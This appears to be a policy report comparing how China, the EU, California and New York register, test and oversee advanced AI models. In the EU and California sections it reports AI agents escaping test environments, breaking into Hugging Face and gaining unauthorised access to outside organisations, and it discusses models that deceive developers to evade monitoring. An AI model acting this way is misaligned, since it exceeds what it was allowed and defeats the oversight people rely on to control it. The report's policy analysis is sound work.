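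This gives officials two linked lists, one of models and one of products that call them. If CAC found a serious fault in a filed model, it could look for the products that depend on that model. The lighter route also helps foreign companies. Sabio, in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, explains that they can build a Chinese product around a filed model without filing their own.

TC260-003 required providers that built on another company's model to choose one already filed with the authorities. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, while some lawyers thought a company could still file a foreign model after enough retraining. The 2024 draft of the national standard dropped the clause.

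### When a service changes

A provider must update its entry in the algorithm register within ten working days of a change to the information it filed. Under the Interim Measures, the same procedures for changing and cancelling entries apply to generative AI. A change in the model's behaviour is harder to recognise than a new company name or field of use, because the filed information can stay accurate even when the model's answers change.

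The national standard requires a provider to repeat its own safety assessment after every "important" update or upgrade and to record the result. It does not define "important", so a company that retrains its chatbot every two weeks could treat each version as minor and never repeat the assessment. Bit Wise found signs that officials stay in contact with providers after launch, as they do with social media platforms, so CAC has some chance of noticing.

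The standard has further rules for models that run on phones or other devices. Providers cannot replace these models as easily as those on their own servers. The device must receive security updates whenever it is online, and the provider must repeatedly remind users to update if they have gone a long time without a major model update. In July 2026 CAC announced that seven generative AI services for phones had completed filing, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

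### How many services have filed, and how long it takes

By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed filing and 105 products had completed the lighter registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 more filings and 330 more registrations in 2025.

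Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that CAC's totals as of 28 February 2026 were 796 filings and 481 registrations. It also reports that CAC added 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April, which brings the totals to 868 and 530.

This growth puts pressure on the staff who do the testing. In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting full tests to riskier models. That August, when 190 models were on the list, the head of CAC promised to simplify filing and reduce its cost to companies.

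Beijing had about 30 percent of the country's filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that city officials said at a press conference the following month that individual guidance for companies had cut the average filing time from four months to two. Through this technical support, officials help companies meet the standard as well as judging whether they do. Companies elsewhere may wait longer. Tech Jack Solutions estimates three to six months for a full filing and two to three for the lighter procedure.

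Companies in this market release new models several times a year, so two months is a long time. Bit Wise suggested that some might respond by launching abroad first or by selling to businesses instead of the public.

### What happens to unfiled services

If no other law sets a penalty for a violation, officials can use the Interim Measures to warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the violation by a deadline. If the provider refuses to correct the violation or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. For a service based abroad, CAC can ask other agencies to use "technical measures", which could mean blocking access from China.

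App stores do some of the enforcement. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), describes a leading store's announcement on 31 July 2023 that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services. The store told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China. The American registry proposal would similarly make business customers check for registration. An app store is better placed to do this than most customers because it already reviews every app and can remove it from all users' searches at once.

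Official campaigns are larger. Merits & Tree reports that in the first stage of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The digest doesn't say how many of those products had failed to file, and some may have broken other rules. Still, the number of products is about ten times the combined total of filings and registrations in April.

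CAC therefore probably has a nearly complete list of the major public services, which depend on app stores and are hard to hide. Its list of small products probably has many more gaps. Comparing the list with all the models in China would be misleading, because many never need to be filed. In May 2024 the technology news site 36kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which only about 45 percent had been filed. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public service.

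### Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks

The filing tests mostly examine the content of a model's answers. They are much weaker at measuring what the model could help someone do, such as break into a computer network or make a pathogen more dangerous. A grader might well fail an answer that explained how to make a nerve agent, since the 31 risks include terrorism and threats to national security. But the standard does not require any questions on weapons or hacking. It also covers only answers to set questions, not what the model could do with tools.

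The earlier technical document, TC260-003, went slightly further. It told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malicious software or help to create biological or chemical weapons, but it gave no tests for these. The 2024 draft of the national standard removed the passage, and the final list of 31 risks names none of them.

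The final standard's cybersecurity measures mainly protect the model from attackers. Providers must audit their code for vulnerabilities, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), and watch for users who try to hijack the model with malicious instructions. TC260-003 also included a security assessment of the hardware and software supply chain, as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) notes. A model could meet all these requirements and still be very good at attacking other computers.

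National legislation has begun to address AI safety more broadly. On 28 October 2025, China's legislature added a clause on promoting AI safety and development to the Cybersecurity Law, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025). The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, called for faster work on a dedicated AI law. Chinese authorities and laboratories can also study dangerous capabilities outside the filing process, so the filing tests' narrow content is not evidence that either group ignores these risks.

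CAC could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the existing procedure fairly easily, because it already has access to models before launch and the power to delay their release. It would need testers with expertise in biology and network security, and longer tests might undo Beijing's progress in cutting waiting times. The tests would also come too late for some loss-of-control risks, which can arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally and has nothing to file.

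## The European Union's notification duty and inspection powers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It requires companies to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, of their most powerful general-purpose models, often before they have finished training them. The Commission collects information from the companies and can inspect a model, restrict it or order it off the market. Companies do not need its approval before releasing a model, whereas in China officials must approve an AI service before it is offered to the public.

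This procedure is separate from the EU's public database of AI systems, which covers "high-risk" systems. The European Commission gives employment, law enforcement and border control as examples of sensitive uses. A company that sells recruitment software built on an OpenAI model would register the software in the database. OpenAI would deal with the Commission about the model itself, under a separate chapter of the Act.

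The two sets of rules also start at different times. According to the European Commission press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

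### Which models a company must notify

Every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU has some duties, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have more. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies made systemic-risk models.

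The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. The second condition can bring the deadline forward considerably, because companies plan large training runs in advance. Mondaq's *Clarifying Obligations Under The AI Act* (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute in the Commission's draft guidelines. One uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. The other uses the hardware:

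compute ≈ number of chips × operations per second × share of full speed × seconds of training

Suppose a company plans to train a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 percent of that speed. The total is about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. The company knows this once it has settled the plan, so its two weeks to notify could end before training begins. The reporting rule that the United States withdrew in 2025 also covered planned training, but only above 10^26 operations.

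The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. That could be little more than the calculation above, and far less than the American registry proposal would require. The EU gets further details through other duties.

A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A very large model that only predicted the weather would probably not be general-purpose, so it would not need this exception. The argument would be harder to make for a chatbot. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the stricter duties apply.

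The Commission can also designate a model that its provider has not notified, or one below the compute threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists criteria for these decisions, and according to the Commission's guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore face the stricter duties if it were unusually good at operating other software. Its provider could ask for a reassessment after six months, but would need new reasons.

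Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, but sets no deadline for the first list. The Commission must protect trade secrets when it publishes, which could leave the list incomplete, because a company may have to notify the Commission about a model months before announcing it. The list need not include the contents of the notices, so customers could use it to check a model's status but would learn little about its safety.

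### What providers must document

The main duties are as follows.

| What the provider must do | Which models | Who can use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Write technical documentation | All general-purpose models | The authorities |
| Explain the model's capabilities and limits | All general-purpose models | Companies that build the model into their products |
| Adopt a policy for respecting copyright | All general-purpose models | Copyright holders and the authorities |
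| Publish a summary of the training content | All general-purpose models | Anyone |
| Test the model, including by simulated attacks | Systemic-risk models | The provider and the Commission |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic-risk models | The provider and the Commission |
| Report serious incidents | Systemic-risk models | The Commission |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber-attack | Systemic-risk models | The provider and the Commission |

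These documents go to different people because they need different information. A hospital software company needs to know that a model handles Portuguese poorly, but not how the developer trained it. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used pirated books needs the public summary, though it may be too general to tell. The Act exempts some open-source models from part of the documentation, but not those with systemic risk.

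Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, a company may owe the Commission full documentation for its newest model but nothing for an older one that many customers still use.

Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that are much closer to those in the American debate than to those covered by China's filing tests. The Commission names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

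### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act describes these duties in general terms. To make them more specific, independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs still has to obey the Act.

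Under the safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework, its general plan for finding, measuring and limiting serious risks. For each systemic-risk model, the company then sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and updates the report on a timetable. The report includes information that the short legal notice leaves out, such as how the company assessed the model and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The chapter also covers incident reports and the risks of models that act autonomously.

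Signatories also agree to use outside evaluators. This matters because a company that tests its own model has a commercial interest in a good result. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, describes outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act itself. A company that has not signed might argue that thorough internal tests satisfy the law.

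Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories of the Code. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the Code.

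The EU therefore gets much of its detailed knowledge about models through the Code, but companies can decline to sign it. A company that declines must find another way to prove that it complies, and officials may ask it more questions. Before August 2026, officials could not punish a company for ignoring those questions.

### Powers since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the provider.

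The Commission usually starts with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required and set a deadline. The company can be fined for not answering or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of enforcement, because officials cannot otherwise judge whether a provider is meeting its duties.

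Article 92, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Officials therefore do not need to prove a violation before they test a model.

The European Commission set out the detailed rules for these tests in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials can ask to use the model through a programming interface, as a customer would, and can also ask for its source code, its weights and access to the computers that run it. They may inspect and change the system's state while they use it. Their access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees, and the company may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation.

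These provisions allow much better tests than an ordinary user account does. With access to the weights, testers could remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them. They could also look inside the model for signs of behaviour that does not appear in its answers.

The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging of the officials' activity, which helps keep the test questions out of the model's training data.

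The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf. Before appointing one, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and look at any of the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. These checks guard against conflicts of interest, but they may also make recruitment difficult, because the people with the most experience of testing advanced models often gained it by working for the companies that make them.

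If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. This emergency power comes close to a licensing authority's power to refuse permission, except that the Commission must act to block the model.

The procedure for imposing a fine is slower. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can also see the evidence, within limits that protect other firms' secrets. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which reproduces the regulation, the Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers did.

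The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum fine under the American reporting rule is $10,000.

Officials can also inspect a company's premises and interview people there, but Mondaq describes that power only for certain AI systems. These include systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Since the leading developers sell both models and chatbots, an inspection of a chatbot could well reveal information about the model.

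### The year before enforcement

Between August 2025 and August 2026, companies had legal duties but the Commission could not enforce them. Its staff instead held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, where they discussed risk assessments with companies and suggested improvements. The Commission says these dialogues remain its preferred first tool. They also give companies some technical help, since a company can learn what officials expect before it breaks the rules.

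The Commission had planned to use alerts from the scientific panel as another source of information that year (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). But it did not appoint the panel's 60 experts until June 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*). The panel could therefore have sent alerts for only the last two of the twelve months.

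In spring 2026, officials depended heavily on companies' goodwill for access to their models. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and let only selected companies use it. CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model* reports that by 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access. OpenAI had volunteered access to its own cybersecurity model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the only European authority to have tested Mythos directly was the AI Security Institute in the UK, which is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act.

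Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that from August requests for such access would be mandatory where necessary. That answers the legal part of the criticism, but the Commission still needs people and computers to use the access.

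### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers in late August 2026, less than a month after receiving them. According to Mondaq, it sent two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Arab48 reports that they included Chinese companies.

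More than 30 companies had published no detailed summary a year after the duty began, which suggests that many providers did not take the duty seriously while there was no penalty. Some may have had a legitimate reason, because models released before August 2025 have an extra two years to comply.

The security questions followed two serious incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, escaped from a test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. During Anthropic's tests, a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Financial Express article *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* relays a Reuters report that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them.

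In September, a Commission spokesperson said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was also building secure environments to test such models itself, and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this.

According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Virkkunen told the panel that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews as reporting that both companies had already supplied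 documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

By early November, the Commission was studying the replies to its August security questions. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second, more specific set. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, what kind had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices.

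Virkkunen said the two companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked complete information. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said officials had learned of some cases from the press and companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Such gaps in companies' knowledge weaken any system based on self-reporting, because a company cannot report an escape it has not noticed. Fines will help only if they lead companies to monitor their agents more closely.

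She also said that opening investigations was still possible. The "investigation" that Euronews reported in October therefore seems to have been requests for information, not formal proceedings that could lead to a fine.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act does not apply to the incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, this exemption places testing outside the Act.

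The argument for exemption is strongest for a model that no customer has ever used. If such a model breaks out of a laboratory's test environment, the wording suggests that it is still in development and outside the definition, however much harm it does. The argument is much weaker for a model already on sale, because a company that tests an existing product is not using it "before" it reaches the market.

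Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The notification duty supports this reading, because it can begin when a provider learns that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be months before release. The Commission also tells companies to notify it when they know they are "developing" one of the most advanced models. The duty would make little sense if the Act excluded every unreleased model.

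A court could reconcile the provisions by deciding that a company must notify the Commission of a model during development but owes the other duties only after release. Officials would then learn that a dangerous model existed but would not clearly have the power to demand safer tests before release, the stage at which recent incidents have occurred. The Commission could still question the company about models already on the market, and a company that tests all its models in the same environment would have difficulty answering without also describing how it treats unreleased ones.

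If only release brings a model fully under the Act, a developer could keep its most capable model for its own research and give the Commission little more than a notice.

### Burden, compute and staff

Companies have complained that the rules are burdensome, as Kaplan did when Meta rejected the Code. The Commission replies that the Code makes compliance easier and that it has simplified other parts of the Act. It estimated, for example, that its 2025 proposal to amend the Act would let another 8,250 mid-sized companies benefit from concessions previously reserved for smaller ones. These changes mostly concern AI systems, so they offer little relief to the developer of a very large model.

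The burden depends on the duty. Notification costs a large developer very little. Outside evaluations, security and continuous monitoring cost much more but reduce the risks most. The documentation duties are harder on small developers, who may have no lawyers and whose models pose no systemic risk.

As budgets grow and chips improve, more models that are not near the frontier will pass the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Office will receive more notices about them. Meanwhile, better algorithms will let some smaller but more dangerous models stay below the threshold.

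According to Mondaq's *Commission Seek AI Guideline Guidance*, the Commission's preliminary view in 2025 was that compute is an "imperfect proxy" but the best available metric for legal certainty. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, accept a provider's argument that a large model is harmless, and designate a small model that could cause harm. In principle, it can use these powers to correct the threshold's errors, but each correction requires staff who can assess a model's capabilities. Raising the threshold would reduce their workload but make designating smaller models more important.

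Staffing is the most serious of the three concerns. In her reply to the member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. At the end of July 2026, the EU announced it had added 38 people to the Office. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

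Forty people can read reports and question companies about them, but they would have more difficulty testing several advanced models at once, especially if developers released new versions during the tests. Cybersecurity specialists also can't easily do the work of specialists in biology, manipulation or loss of control. The Commission has invited bids for outside technical help with AI safety, including a contract for testing agents, which should fill some of these gaps.

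People outside the Office can also help it decide what to investigate. Employees of AI companies can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and businesses that build products on a model can complain about its provider. A programmer who knows that a test environment is badly isolated could alert officials before an agent escapes. The Commission will probably have to examine models on the provider's computers or rely on outside experts with suitable equipment until its own test environments are ready.

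## Disclosure in California and registration in New York

The AI laws of California and New York require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York also requires the largest developers to register. Both states can penalise a large developer that fails to publish or report what it must, lies, or breaks its own safety plan. Unlike the EU's AI Act, these laws do not let officials test a model or order it off the market because it is dangerous.

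California's law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), critics of that bill objected to new liability for harm caused by AI, a duty to build shutdown capabilities into models, and identity checks on cloud computing customers. SB 53 contains none of these and lets companies decide the details of their own safety practices.

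### Which developers and harms the laws cover

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later training by the same developer. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve its reasoning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would cover the model.

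A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This revenue test spares small companies the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers would have only the lighter duties, while a small laboratory owned by a rich technology company would have all of them.

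Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models pass the threshold today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders could check which companies the law covers. The legislature would have to make the changes, whereas the European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new law.

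Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
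- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that people can find elsewhere in a substantially similar form. To rely on that exception, a developer has to compare its model's answers with public sources, as Guha and colleagues did when they checked chatbots' advice on pathogens against Wikipedia.

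A critical safety incident, which a developer must report, is any of the following:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

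This list has a serious gap for cyber incidents. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment and copies another company's customer records. Nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, so the developer would probably have to report the escape only if the model had deceived the developer. Even then, the developer could argue that the test had been designed to provoke deception, or that the escape showed no greater risk of catastrophe.

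Newsom seems to have recognised the problem after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that he used an executive order on 18 September to ask experts how to add loss-of-control incidents like that one to the definition.

### What California requires

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which is its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The company must review the plan at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

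SB 53 does not set the level of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and it requires no particular test. A company has to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it could satisfy the wording without hiring any. It must also follow its own framework, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't. This makes published promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. The state would have a good case against a company that skipped an outside test after promising one for every model, but a much weaker case if the company had promised only to consider such tests.

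Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model, can serve as the report.

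Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from these documents, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and keep that information for five years. SB 53 does not expressly give any office the right to read the full versions.

The state receives other information in confidence. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

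Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send the person who made the report monthly updates on the company's response.

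If such an employee sues, she needs to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. These protections matter because the state relies heavily on what companies choose to tell it, and an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has concealed an incident or ignored its framework.

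SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the law sets no fine for those that don't.

### The first year in California

In early 2026, after SB 53 took effect, California's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released a reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said in February that it was too soon to judge it.

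Published frameworks are weak evidence of the law's effect, because the major developers had adopted them voluntarily before it passed. A clearer sign came in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed a similar bill, when OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. The company evidently paid attention to state law when writing it, but that doesn't show whether its staff follow the framework.

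The Carnegie Endowment's report on how to implement SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 10 November 2026), describes the law as a division of labour. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

Almost a year into the law, the Carnegie report says California still has to decide several basic questions, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. It also says the state will need better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This suggests that in the law's first year, California has relied more on trusting companies than on verifying what they disclose.

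The first official figures are not due until 2027. From 1 January that year, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on incidents, and the Attorney General on disclosures by employees. Both will give only anonymous totals. Because there are so few developers, officials may have to leave out most details to prevent readers from identifying the companies.

People who can check companies' claims are also in demand elsewhere. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which could use his knowledge of the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, has moved to OpenAI.

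Newsom's experts, who included Cuéllar's co-author Gillian Hadfield, delivered their recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they proposed that the state set minimum safety standards and require more incident reports, as well as independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under their proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input.

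These powers would go far beyond disclosure. A shutdown order would resemble the European Commission's emergency power. The bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 included a shutdown requirement, which the order would revive in a stronger form.

### How New York changed its law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes the original version, which covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's abilities. Developers would have had to commission a yearly independent audit and let the Attorney General see their unredacted safety plans.

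Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she considered the bill's duties too broad and not specific enough. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version uses California's definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

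The changes removed the audits, the Attorney General's express access to unredacted plans and the rule on distillation. Without the distillation rule, a company could build a capable small model from a larger one and stay outside the law if the training took less than 10^26 operations.

The shared wording reduces paperwork. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York differs slightly by requiring companies to describe their practices "in detail", but a thorough document should satisfy both states.

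The main differences are as follows.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, part of the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Large frontier developers |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the office accepts |
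| Protection for whistleblowers | A special chapter | No special section; existing law still applies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to add reporting duties | None for the Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT can add some by regulation |
| First annual report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

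According to *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, from Governor Kathy Hochul's office, Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who sponsored the act, called it the strongest AI transparency law in the country. The act's faster incident reporting, its register and the oversight office's power to write new rules support his claim, but the lack of a whistleblower section counts against it.

### DIGIT and its portal

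The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the scheme from inside New York's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul wants DIGIT to become the state's central authority for digital safety, and *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, published by her office, describes frontier developers as DIGIT's first task.

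DIGIT is very new. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that in September 2026 Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, although specialists elsewhere in the department were already working on the act. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* reports that the state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the act.

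The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large frontier developers that operate in the state must register by 1 January 2027. The act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so a developer based abroad might have to register. The federal reporting rule withdrawn in 2025 would not have applied to a foreign company that trained its models abroad.

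To register, a company files a disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must give:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its main office and each of its New York offices
- its major owners
- three people whom officials can contact about the act.

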